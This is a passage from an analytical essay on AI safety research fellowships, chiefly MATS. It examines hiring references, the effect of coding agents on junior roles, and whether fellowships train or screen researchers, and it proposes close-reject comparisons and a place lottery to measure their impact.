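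The technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to gain value as AI does more of the routine experimental work, while Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most in demand within a year or two. Both could be right if each team needs one person with a new idea and several who can manage the work. Predictions in the 2024 interviews were also mixed. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but thought the three types were still useful.

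### AI agents and junior researchers

AI agents are programs that can write, run and correct code with little help. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features. Employers found that senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and someone had to rewrite later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

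Google DeepMind now lets applicants use coding agents in all its engineering interviews, and expects most who don't to fail. It says it mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong agents, and doesn't require research experience for every role. Kidd said in early 2026 that some other companies had also begun to allow AI in coding interviews. MATS was still testing applicants without it, partly because tests that allow AI are harder to design and mark. So for a time, it was screening applicants for the ability to code without AI, which some employers had stopped testing separately.

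The weights in MATS's scoring may also need to change. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026), the score for empirical applicants that summer gave 50% to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Software engineering made up about 10% of the total score and machine-learning engineering about 17%. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, told Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that demand was shifting from machine-learning research towards software engineering, though research taste still mattered.

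Shah's view seems to conflict with the expectation that agents will do the coding, but the two are compatible if employers mainly want engineers who can direct agents and judge their work. That usually favours experienced people, though Kidd pointed out that the tools are so new that a young person who uses them constantly may know them better than someone who spent ten years in a job without them.

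Agents also make it harder to judge a fellow by their paper. If an agent wrote the code for an experiment, an employer can't tell from the code whether the fellow would have caught a serious mistake. The fellow's mentor might know from having asked why a result looked too good. So automation could reduce the number of junior jobs while making references more important for those that remain.

There is little sign yet that the number of fellowship places is falling. MATS added a third cohort in 2026, and Anthropic now starts several a year. But a fellowship isn't a permanent job, and the changes the employers predicted might not arrive until 2027 or later. Jobs could become harder to get even without automation. Kidd cited an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40–70%. If applications grew by 50% a year, they would more than triple in three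 years while the field roughly doubled.

### Three ways to improve the filter

Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. The extension after the main programme is a better test of independence because mentors are around less. Fellows keep doing research throughout, so the longer observation doesn't interfere with a programme's research. But money spent on extensions can't fund new fellows, so fewer people are assessed.

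Other employers instead suggested a four-week work trial used only for hiring, which they thought could screen four to five times as many people. That estimate fits a programme of 16 to 20 weeks, such as Anthropic's. A twelve-week MATS summer has time for three such trials, so it could screen three times as many people with the same number of desks.

If a four-week trial in the earlier example recommended the same eight suitable people in every hundred but also 12 unsuitable ones, only 40% of those recommended would be suitable, compared with two thirds after three months. But a programme that used the shorter trial to assess three times as many people would find 24 suitable researchers instead of eight. An employer with one vacancy would still prefer the three-month reference, but the trial might be better for a field that is short of people.

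A month-long trial would produce very little research, since even ten weeks at MATS is seldom enough to finish a paper. It would also favour people who start quickly, and someone with a job or children might find it harder to leave home for that long with no project at the end. Neel Nanda's preparatory phase is the closest existing version, but it is online and leads to a research place for those he chooses, which makes the time easier to justify.

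The third proposal is for each fellow to leave with a written evaluation from their mentor, with the same headings for everyone. Employers suggested headings including research taste, speed, communication and independence. The evaluations would take less time from research than a work trial and would let employers compare fellows from different streams.

MATS already asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Since those ratings mostly reflected one overall impression, a longer form might look more precise without giving employers much more information. Asking how a fellow ranks among everyone the mentor has supervised, or for similar comparisons, would help, though a first-time mentor would have nobody to compare the fellow with.

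Mentors and fellows could also become less honest. In winter 2023–24, mentors told MATS that 77% of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, nearly twice the share they thought could get a safety job at an AI company. They drew that distinction in a survey for the organisers, but they might be more generous on a form that decides whether someone they like gets a job. Fellows would have more reason to hide mistakes from their mentors, the problem that Scholar Support was set up to solve.

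### Jobs that the filter doesn't reach

A reference from a research mentor is much less useful for production jobs at a frontier lab, where staff build successful safety methods into the company's models. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests, for example, must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS reported that people can't learn this work outside a frontier lab and need the skills of a senior software engineer to do it, so labs fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ. For research roles, which involve testing new safety methods, labs do consider outsiders with a speciality such as evaluations or a strong commitment to safety.

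Employers suggested having fellows work in a large shared codebase, where they would have to understand other people's code and coordinate their changes. This would teach them skills that a small research project doesn't, but leave less time for research. Fellows who use public models and outside tools, as most of Anthropic's do, don't get this experience either.

Even a fellow whom everyone recommends can't be hired without a vacancy. Some large organisations told MATS that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring even when they clearly had the capacity to supervise more people. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

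In governance, employers found that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They also wanted people who could work with opponents and accept compromises. A mentor who has supervised a policy paper can judge the argument, but may never have seen the fellow in a difficult meeting. Employers preferred placements in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, where a supervisor would see how the fellow handles those meetings. MATS based these findings on only a few governance interviews.

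### Who already has a referee?

Relying on trusted referees favours people who already know some. According to MATS, its streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the others. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the referee alone, because people with such contacts are also more likely to have relevant experience.

Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, knowing only whether someone had a referee at an AI safety organisation would distinguish a ranked applicant from an unranked one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 140 had no such referee, so the programme still admits newcomers. Once admitted, they get the kind of reference that makes the next application easier.

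Experienced people from other fields may have more trouble. Five of the hiring-side interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described screening questions about candidates' values that depended on having attended the right events, joined known programmes or used the community's vocabulary. Three organisations struggled to judge credentials from outside. One applicant with roughly 15 years in senior digital product work found that organisations couldn't think how to use them. Most of the 18 professionals in the study came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have been more frustrated than career changers in general.

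One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single assessment of how well they could write, analyse a problem and make recommendations. Every federal agency recognised a pass, and those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. They didn't need to know anyone in government. But they were all joining the same employer. AI safety organisations are separate employers, so they would have to agree on an assessment and trust the result enough to hire someone none of them had worked with.

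## Do fellowships train researchers or mainly screen them?

If every AI safety employer trusted one assessment, as the federal agencies did, employers would get much of what fellowships now give them without anyone paying for mentors, stipends or a summer in Berkeley. How much the field would lose by replacing fellowships with that assessment depends on how much fellows learn during them.

### The best case for each side

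The case for training rests on apprenticeship. Kidd argues that researchers take a long time to develop, that many people drop out, and that they need unwritten knowledge they can get only from a small number of mentors. Tomasz could have read in a guide that a null result is worth reporting, but he learned what to do with one by taking it to his mentor. Kidd adds that many rejected MATS applicants are already very good researchers or engineers, who apply because working alone would be worse for them. Some already have AI safety research experience they can show employers, so they probably want more from MATS than a credential.

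The case for screening is that programmes like MATS admit people who tend to do well wherever they go. MATS made offers to about 6% of applicants in summer 2026, and Kidd says it deliberately picks the strongest people it can find. The twelve-week programme is also short compared with the years fellows have already spent learning to code and do research, and nearly all of them cared about AI safety before they applied. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, suggests that MATS may be reporting the results of its selection as the effect of its training.

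Thomas-Walters draws this suggestion from the 30% of surveyed alumni who would have come without a stipend, since people that motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people would also come unpaid to a programme that taught them a great deal.

Fellows also meet collaborators and gain a credential that employers recognise. Both can help their careers even if their research hasn't improved and employers could have learned as much about them without the credential. A fellowship may also speed up entry into the field, so that someone becomes a safety researcher in one year instead of two. Kidd considers this the main purpose of MATS.

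These accounts make different predictions.

| If fellowships mainly... | A longer programme | More of a mentor's time | A year or two later, close rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train people | Keeps making fellows better | Improves fellows' research | Do worse research, unless they learned elsewhere |
| Screen people | Helps until the mentor has seen enough to judge | Adds little after that point | Are as good, but harder for employers to spot |
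| Provide contacts and credentials | Adds little once fellows know people | Matters less than whom the mentor knows | Are as skilled, with fewer collaborators and offers |
| Speed up entry | Helps only if it gets fellows hired sooner | Helps fellows to be ready sooner | Have caught up, or nearly |

The evidence on programme length and mentors' time fits both the training account and the screening account. MATS fellows who stay for the extension publish more, but MATS chooses who stays. Alumni got less from mentors who had little time for them, but a mentor who has only 20 minutes a week also can't judge a fellow well or write a detailed reference. Some employers said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone is independent, so even a programme that taught nothing might do better by running longer. The predictions about close rejects are therefore the ones worth testing.

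### The number nobody has published

Suppose that 80% of a programme's fellows work in AI safety a year after finishing. If 70% of the applicants it narrowly rejected do too, the programme added 10 percentage points. If only 30% do, it added 50. The programme would report the same 80% in both cases, but each extra researcher would have cost five times as much in the first.

Thomas-Walters reviewed the published claims of 17 programmes, including MATS, PIBBSS, ERA, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program. She used AI to find the claims and then checked every figure against the live page. None of the programmes had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. All 17 score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details,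 so each could use its own records to compare its fellows with the applicants it rejected.

The unpublished evidence may be better. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them. A commenter objected that a grant-maker wants to know which available grant is best, which is different from measuring what one programme caused. The audit has already prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only for a funding application, and to say it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

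The gap in outcomes between fellows and close rejects would need careful interpretation even if a programme published it. Some applicants give up on AI safety because they were rejected. Without the programme, 40% of close rejects might have entered the field instead of 30%, which would make the programme's true contribution 40 points rather than 50. The gap also combines all the fellowship's effects, so a fellow who got a job through new skills counts the same as one who got it through a mentor's phone call.

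### What alumni say helped them

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job said MATS had contributed by increasing their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had contributed by giving them "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise. About 39 people had got that far, so the percentages probably represent about 19 and 15 people, a difference too small to favour either the training or the screening explanation.

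In the same survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS reported the two answers as one figure, though they express very different degrees of belief. If the answers split evenly, and "possibly" meant a 25% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, only about 39% of the publications would have depended on MATS.

Fewer people reported other kinds of help with publishing. About 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said MATS had made the quality "much higher", and the survey asked nothing more direct about whether it led to better research. The figures for speed seem low for a programme that aims at speed, perhaps because people who thought their paper wouldn't exist without MATS had little reason to say it had appeared sooner.

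Fellows gained at least as much from contacts as from skills. Through MATS, 63% of respondents met a research collaborator and 54% met a mentor or adviser, though 15% made no connections of the kinds listed. The other fellows were rated the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part by 82% of respondents, compared with 72% for the mentors. One alumnus said that being part of the community made them more likely to work hard and to direct big life decisions towards AI safety. Joining a community is neither training nor screening, and it might matter more than either for someone who would otherwise have returned to ordinary software work.

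The 2025 alumni survey asked about the same thing, but its results are available only in the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, which MATS may never have checked. Its table lists how many respondents named each way in which MATS had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
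| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

According to the commentary under the table, connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and alumni named skill less often, but skill is at the top of the table. The commentary makes sense only if the CV, connections and reference are added together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill. But the survey had three options for contacts and credentials and only one for skill, and people could apparently choose more than one. If the survey had also listed three kinds of skill, such as coding, experimental design and writing, skill might have had the higher total.

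### Why asking fellows can't settle it

Even if alumni answered honestly, these surveys would leave the question open, because alumni can only guess how they would have developed without the fellowship. Those who design better experiments two years after starting MATS naturally credit the program, but they would probably also have improved if they had spent those years on a grant or in another fellowship.

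A former fellow can't be sure why he was hired. He might credit what he learned when the manager hardly looked at his work and trusted his mentor. Or he might credit the fellowship's name on his CV when he got the job because his interview answers were much better than they would have been a year earlier. One alumnus credited their job in AI alignment to the skills they built at MATS and the workshop paper they wrote there, and probably couldn't have said which of the two the employer cared about.

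Kidd makes a different argument, based on applicants' choices. A MATS stipend is modest, and a place there carries less prestige than a full-time offer from somewhere like Redwood Research or METR. He argues that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option. Their decision to attend is good evidence that they thought MATS was their best option that season. But someone who would have found a safety job six months later would have made the same choice, so the argument supports faster entry into the field more than lasting gains in skill.

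### What happened to people who just missed NIH grants

Researchers in other fields have compared successful applicants with those who were narrowly rejected. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives training grants to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied every application for these grants from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones.

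They used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares applicants whose review scores fell just above the funder's cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally good, because small differences in score are mostly luck. A researcher plots later publications against score and looks for a jump at the cutoff. If there is one, the grant is the most likely cause.

The jump was about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. That implies that someone who just missed a grant published about five papers and someone who just got one published about six, so about five of the winner's six papers would have appeared anyway. An ordinary regression gave much the same result. Jacob and Lefgren's related paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied the NIH's standard research grants. These grants also led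 to about one extra publication in five years, but that was an increase of only 7% because the applicants were already publishing about 14.

Jacob and Lefgren suggested that the effects were small partly because funding is competitive and a researcher who loses one grant finds another. The same thing happens in AI safety. A comparison between MATS fellows and close rejects would count the blogger yeedrag, whom MATS rejected but Astra accepted, as someone without a fellowship.

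The NIH results apply only partly to AI safety fellowships. As in a fellowship, experts ranked the applicants, who were young scientists, and there were too few grants for all of them. But the applicants already had doctorates in the field, and most had presumably found a laboratory to work in, so the grant mainly gave them money. A fellowship also provides a mentor, colleagues in a shared office and an introduction to a subject that many fellows have never worked in. It could therefore easily have a larger effect than an NIH grant, especially on whether someone enters the field, which a study of people already in biomedical research couldn't measure. But a postdoctoral grant pays for far longer than a twelve-week fellowship.

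The NIH studies show how much of a selected group's success can come from selection. The winners published six papers each, and someone who looked only at them might have credited the grant with all six.

### When screening is worth paying for

Fellowships might be useful even if they taught very little. For example, a mentor's reference could persuade an employer to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, which would give the field another researcher.

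Screening might be more useful than training at the moment. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If juniors are that plentiful, telling employers which of them will need the least help could matter much more than adding one more qualified junior.

Watching people for months also reveals more than a first impression does. Thomas-Walters describes how one senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on how promising they had seemed at first and how promising they seemed later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher made these ratings in retrospect, so hindsight may have influenced the early ones, but an employer who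 relied on first impressions would probably have overlooked both people.

According to Thomas-Walters, a placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. Suppose ten fellows and ten equally able close rejects compete for ten jobs. Without the programme, each group would have got five. With the programme's name on their CVs, the fellows get eight and the close rejects get two. A study would find that 80% of fellows and 20% of close rejects work in AI safety, an apparent effect of 60 percentage points, even though the field gains ten researchers with or without the programme.

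The value to the field therefore depends on how much better the person hired is than the next person on the employer's list. The difference can be large when the employer would otherwise have overlooked the person hired. 80,000 Hours reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person. When the runner-up is just as good, the fellowship has only decided which of two people gets the job. The simplest way to estimate the difference is to ask hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied.

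Screening alone probably doesn't justify the cost of a fellowship. A MATS place costs about $54,000, while a four-week trial at a salary of $200,000 a year would cost an employer about $15,000. The employer would learn less from the trial, but the difference is probably not worth the extra $39,000. The fellows' research or training has to justify the rest of the cost. Screening is worth least when it is repeated, as in a third fellowship, because employers could phone the first two mentors instead.

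### Following up the people who just missed out

The cheapest useful study would use records that programmes already have. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing past applicants' scores with whether they were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Employment and publications are usually public, so the study wouldn't depend on a survey. The main legal difficulty is that applicants gave their information for a decision about their application, so a programme would need their consent or a documented justification to use it in research.

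The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of fellows and close rejects who work in AI safety. If 80% of fellows do, the numbers are:

| Share of close rejects in AI safety | Difference | People needed in each group |
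|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | About 12 |
| 60% | 20 points | About 80 |
| 65% | 15 points | About 135 |
| 70% | 10 points | About 290 |

Comparing the 63 applicants MATS narrowly rejected in summer 2026 with the 63 who narrowly got offers would probably detect a very large difference, of 21 points or more, but not one of 10 points. To detect the smaller difference, MATS would have to combine about five rounds of that size, or several programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends. Pooling would show whether fellowships work in general but not which ones work best.

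These numbers are for a simple comparison of two groups. Regression discontinuity needs more people because it has to separate the effect of getting a place from the effect of the score. If scores are normally distributed and the cutoff is in the middle, it needs nearly three times as many.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a score cutoff would also be awkward at MATS. The central score decides only who reaches the streams, and fewer than one in six of those people got an offer in summer 2026. If the fellowship raised a participant's chances of a safety career by 10 percentage points, the difference at the cutoff would be less than two points, which no realistic sample could detect. Each stream makes its own offers by its own standards, so a better comparison is between the last person each stream accepted and the first person on its waiting list.

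The people on either side of that line should be very similar. If the senior researcher's ratings of 60 juniors are a fair guide to how much such judgements change, an applicant half a point behind another on the ten-point scale would later seem better about 40% of the time, and one three points behind about 6% of the time. But the stream had some reason to rank one person ahead of the other, so the comparison would make the programme look slightly better than it is.

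Programmes would also need to publish their definitions before anyone looked at the data, and have someone who doesn't know which applicants got places judge which of them work in AI safety. One commenter on the audit pointed out that a programme could otherwise analyse the data privately and share the results only if it liked them.

### A lottery for the last places

Choosing fellows at random would remove the remaining bias, but Kidd objected when a commenter suggested it for MATS. He expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) within a few years, so he thinks even a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm. The mentors are unpaid and want the best people, and MATS can't make them take anyone else. The results that matter most, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

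A small lottery would avoid most of these problems. Each mentor would name two applicants they considered about equally good for their stream's last place, and a coin toss would decide who got it. Mentors who saw a clear difference could opt out. If 40 streams took part in each round, two rounds would produce 80 pairs, enough to detect a difference of 20 points. With three cohorts a year, MATS would have an answer about two years after the first toss.

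If the ranking is mostly noise at that point, applicants are already in a lottery without being told, so a random draw is less unfair than it can seem. A commenter suggested explaining the rules in advance and giving the losers a certificate saying they had been selected but lost the draw. The certificate would be kind, but it would also change what the study measured. If employers valued it as much as a place, it would cancel much of the credential effect, and any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from the training, the contacts and the mentor's reference.

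Many applicants who lost a lottery for MATS places would go to other fellowships, as NIH applicants found other grants. Suppose that 80% of people who do any fellowship end up in AI safety, and 40% of people who do none. If half of the losers get a place elsewhere, 60% of the losers will end up in the field, and the difference between winners and losers will be 20 points instead of 40. Those 20 points measure what MATS adds when other programmes exist, which is what its funders want to know. Dividing them by the difference in fellowship attendance between winners and losers, which is one half, gives the effect of doing any fellowship. This is 40 points, provided that the other programmes are as good as MATS. Detecting a difference of 20 points also takes four times as many people as detecting one of 40.

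The study would need to test research ability to tell training from credentials and contacts. Both groups could do the same short research task after 18 months, and experienced researchers could mark it without knowing who had been a fellow. If the fellows had more jobs but did no better on the task, the programme had mostly screened them or introduced them to people. If they did better, the programme had taught them something. Paying 160 people $500 each to do the task would cost $80,000, about as much as one and a half places at MATS.

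A comparison of 80 fellows with 80 unsuccessful applicants could miss a large effect. If 80% of the fellows and 70% of the unsuccessful applicants ended up in AI safety, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 points in favour of the unsuccessful applicants to 23 points in favour of the fellows. Someone might conclude that the fellowship doesn't work, even though it might have added one researcher for every five places.

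The lottery also wouldn't measure the effect on the best applicants, since no stream would leave their admission to chance. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good commented that the organisation runs its programme of about 15 people mostly for the best three, whom it expects to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that such people were the most likely to find a safety job anyway, so a programme may make more difference to borderline applicants. This is plausible for finding a job, but less so for starting an organisation like Apollo Research, whose founder already had a doctorate but needed to meet the right colleagues. A lottery for the last places would help a funder decide whether a cohort should have 130 fellows or 120. For the strongest applicants, the closest thing to a comparison group is the people who turned down an offer, and many of them will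 have done so because they had a better option.
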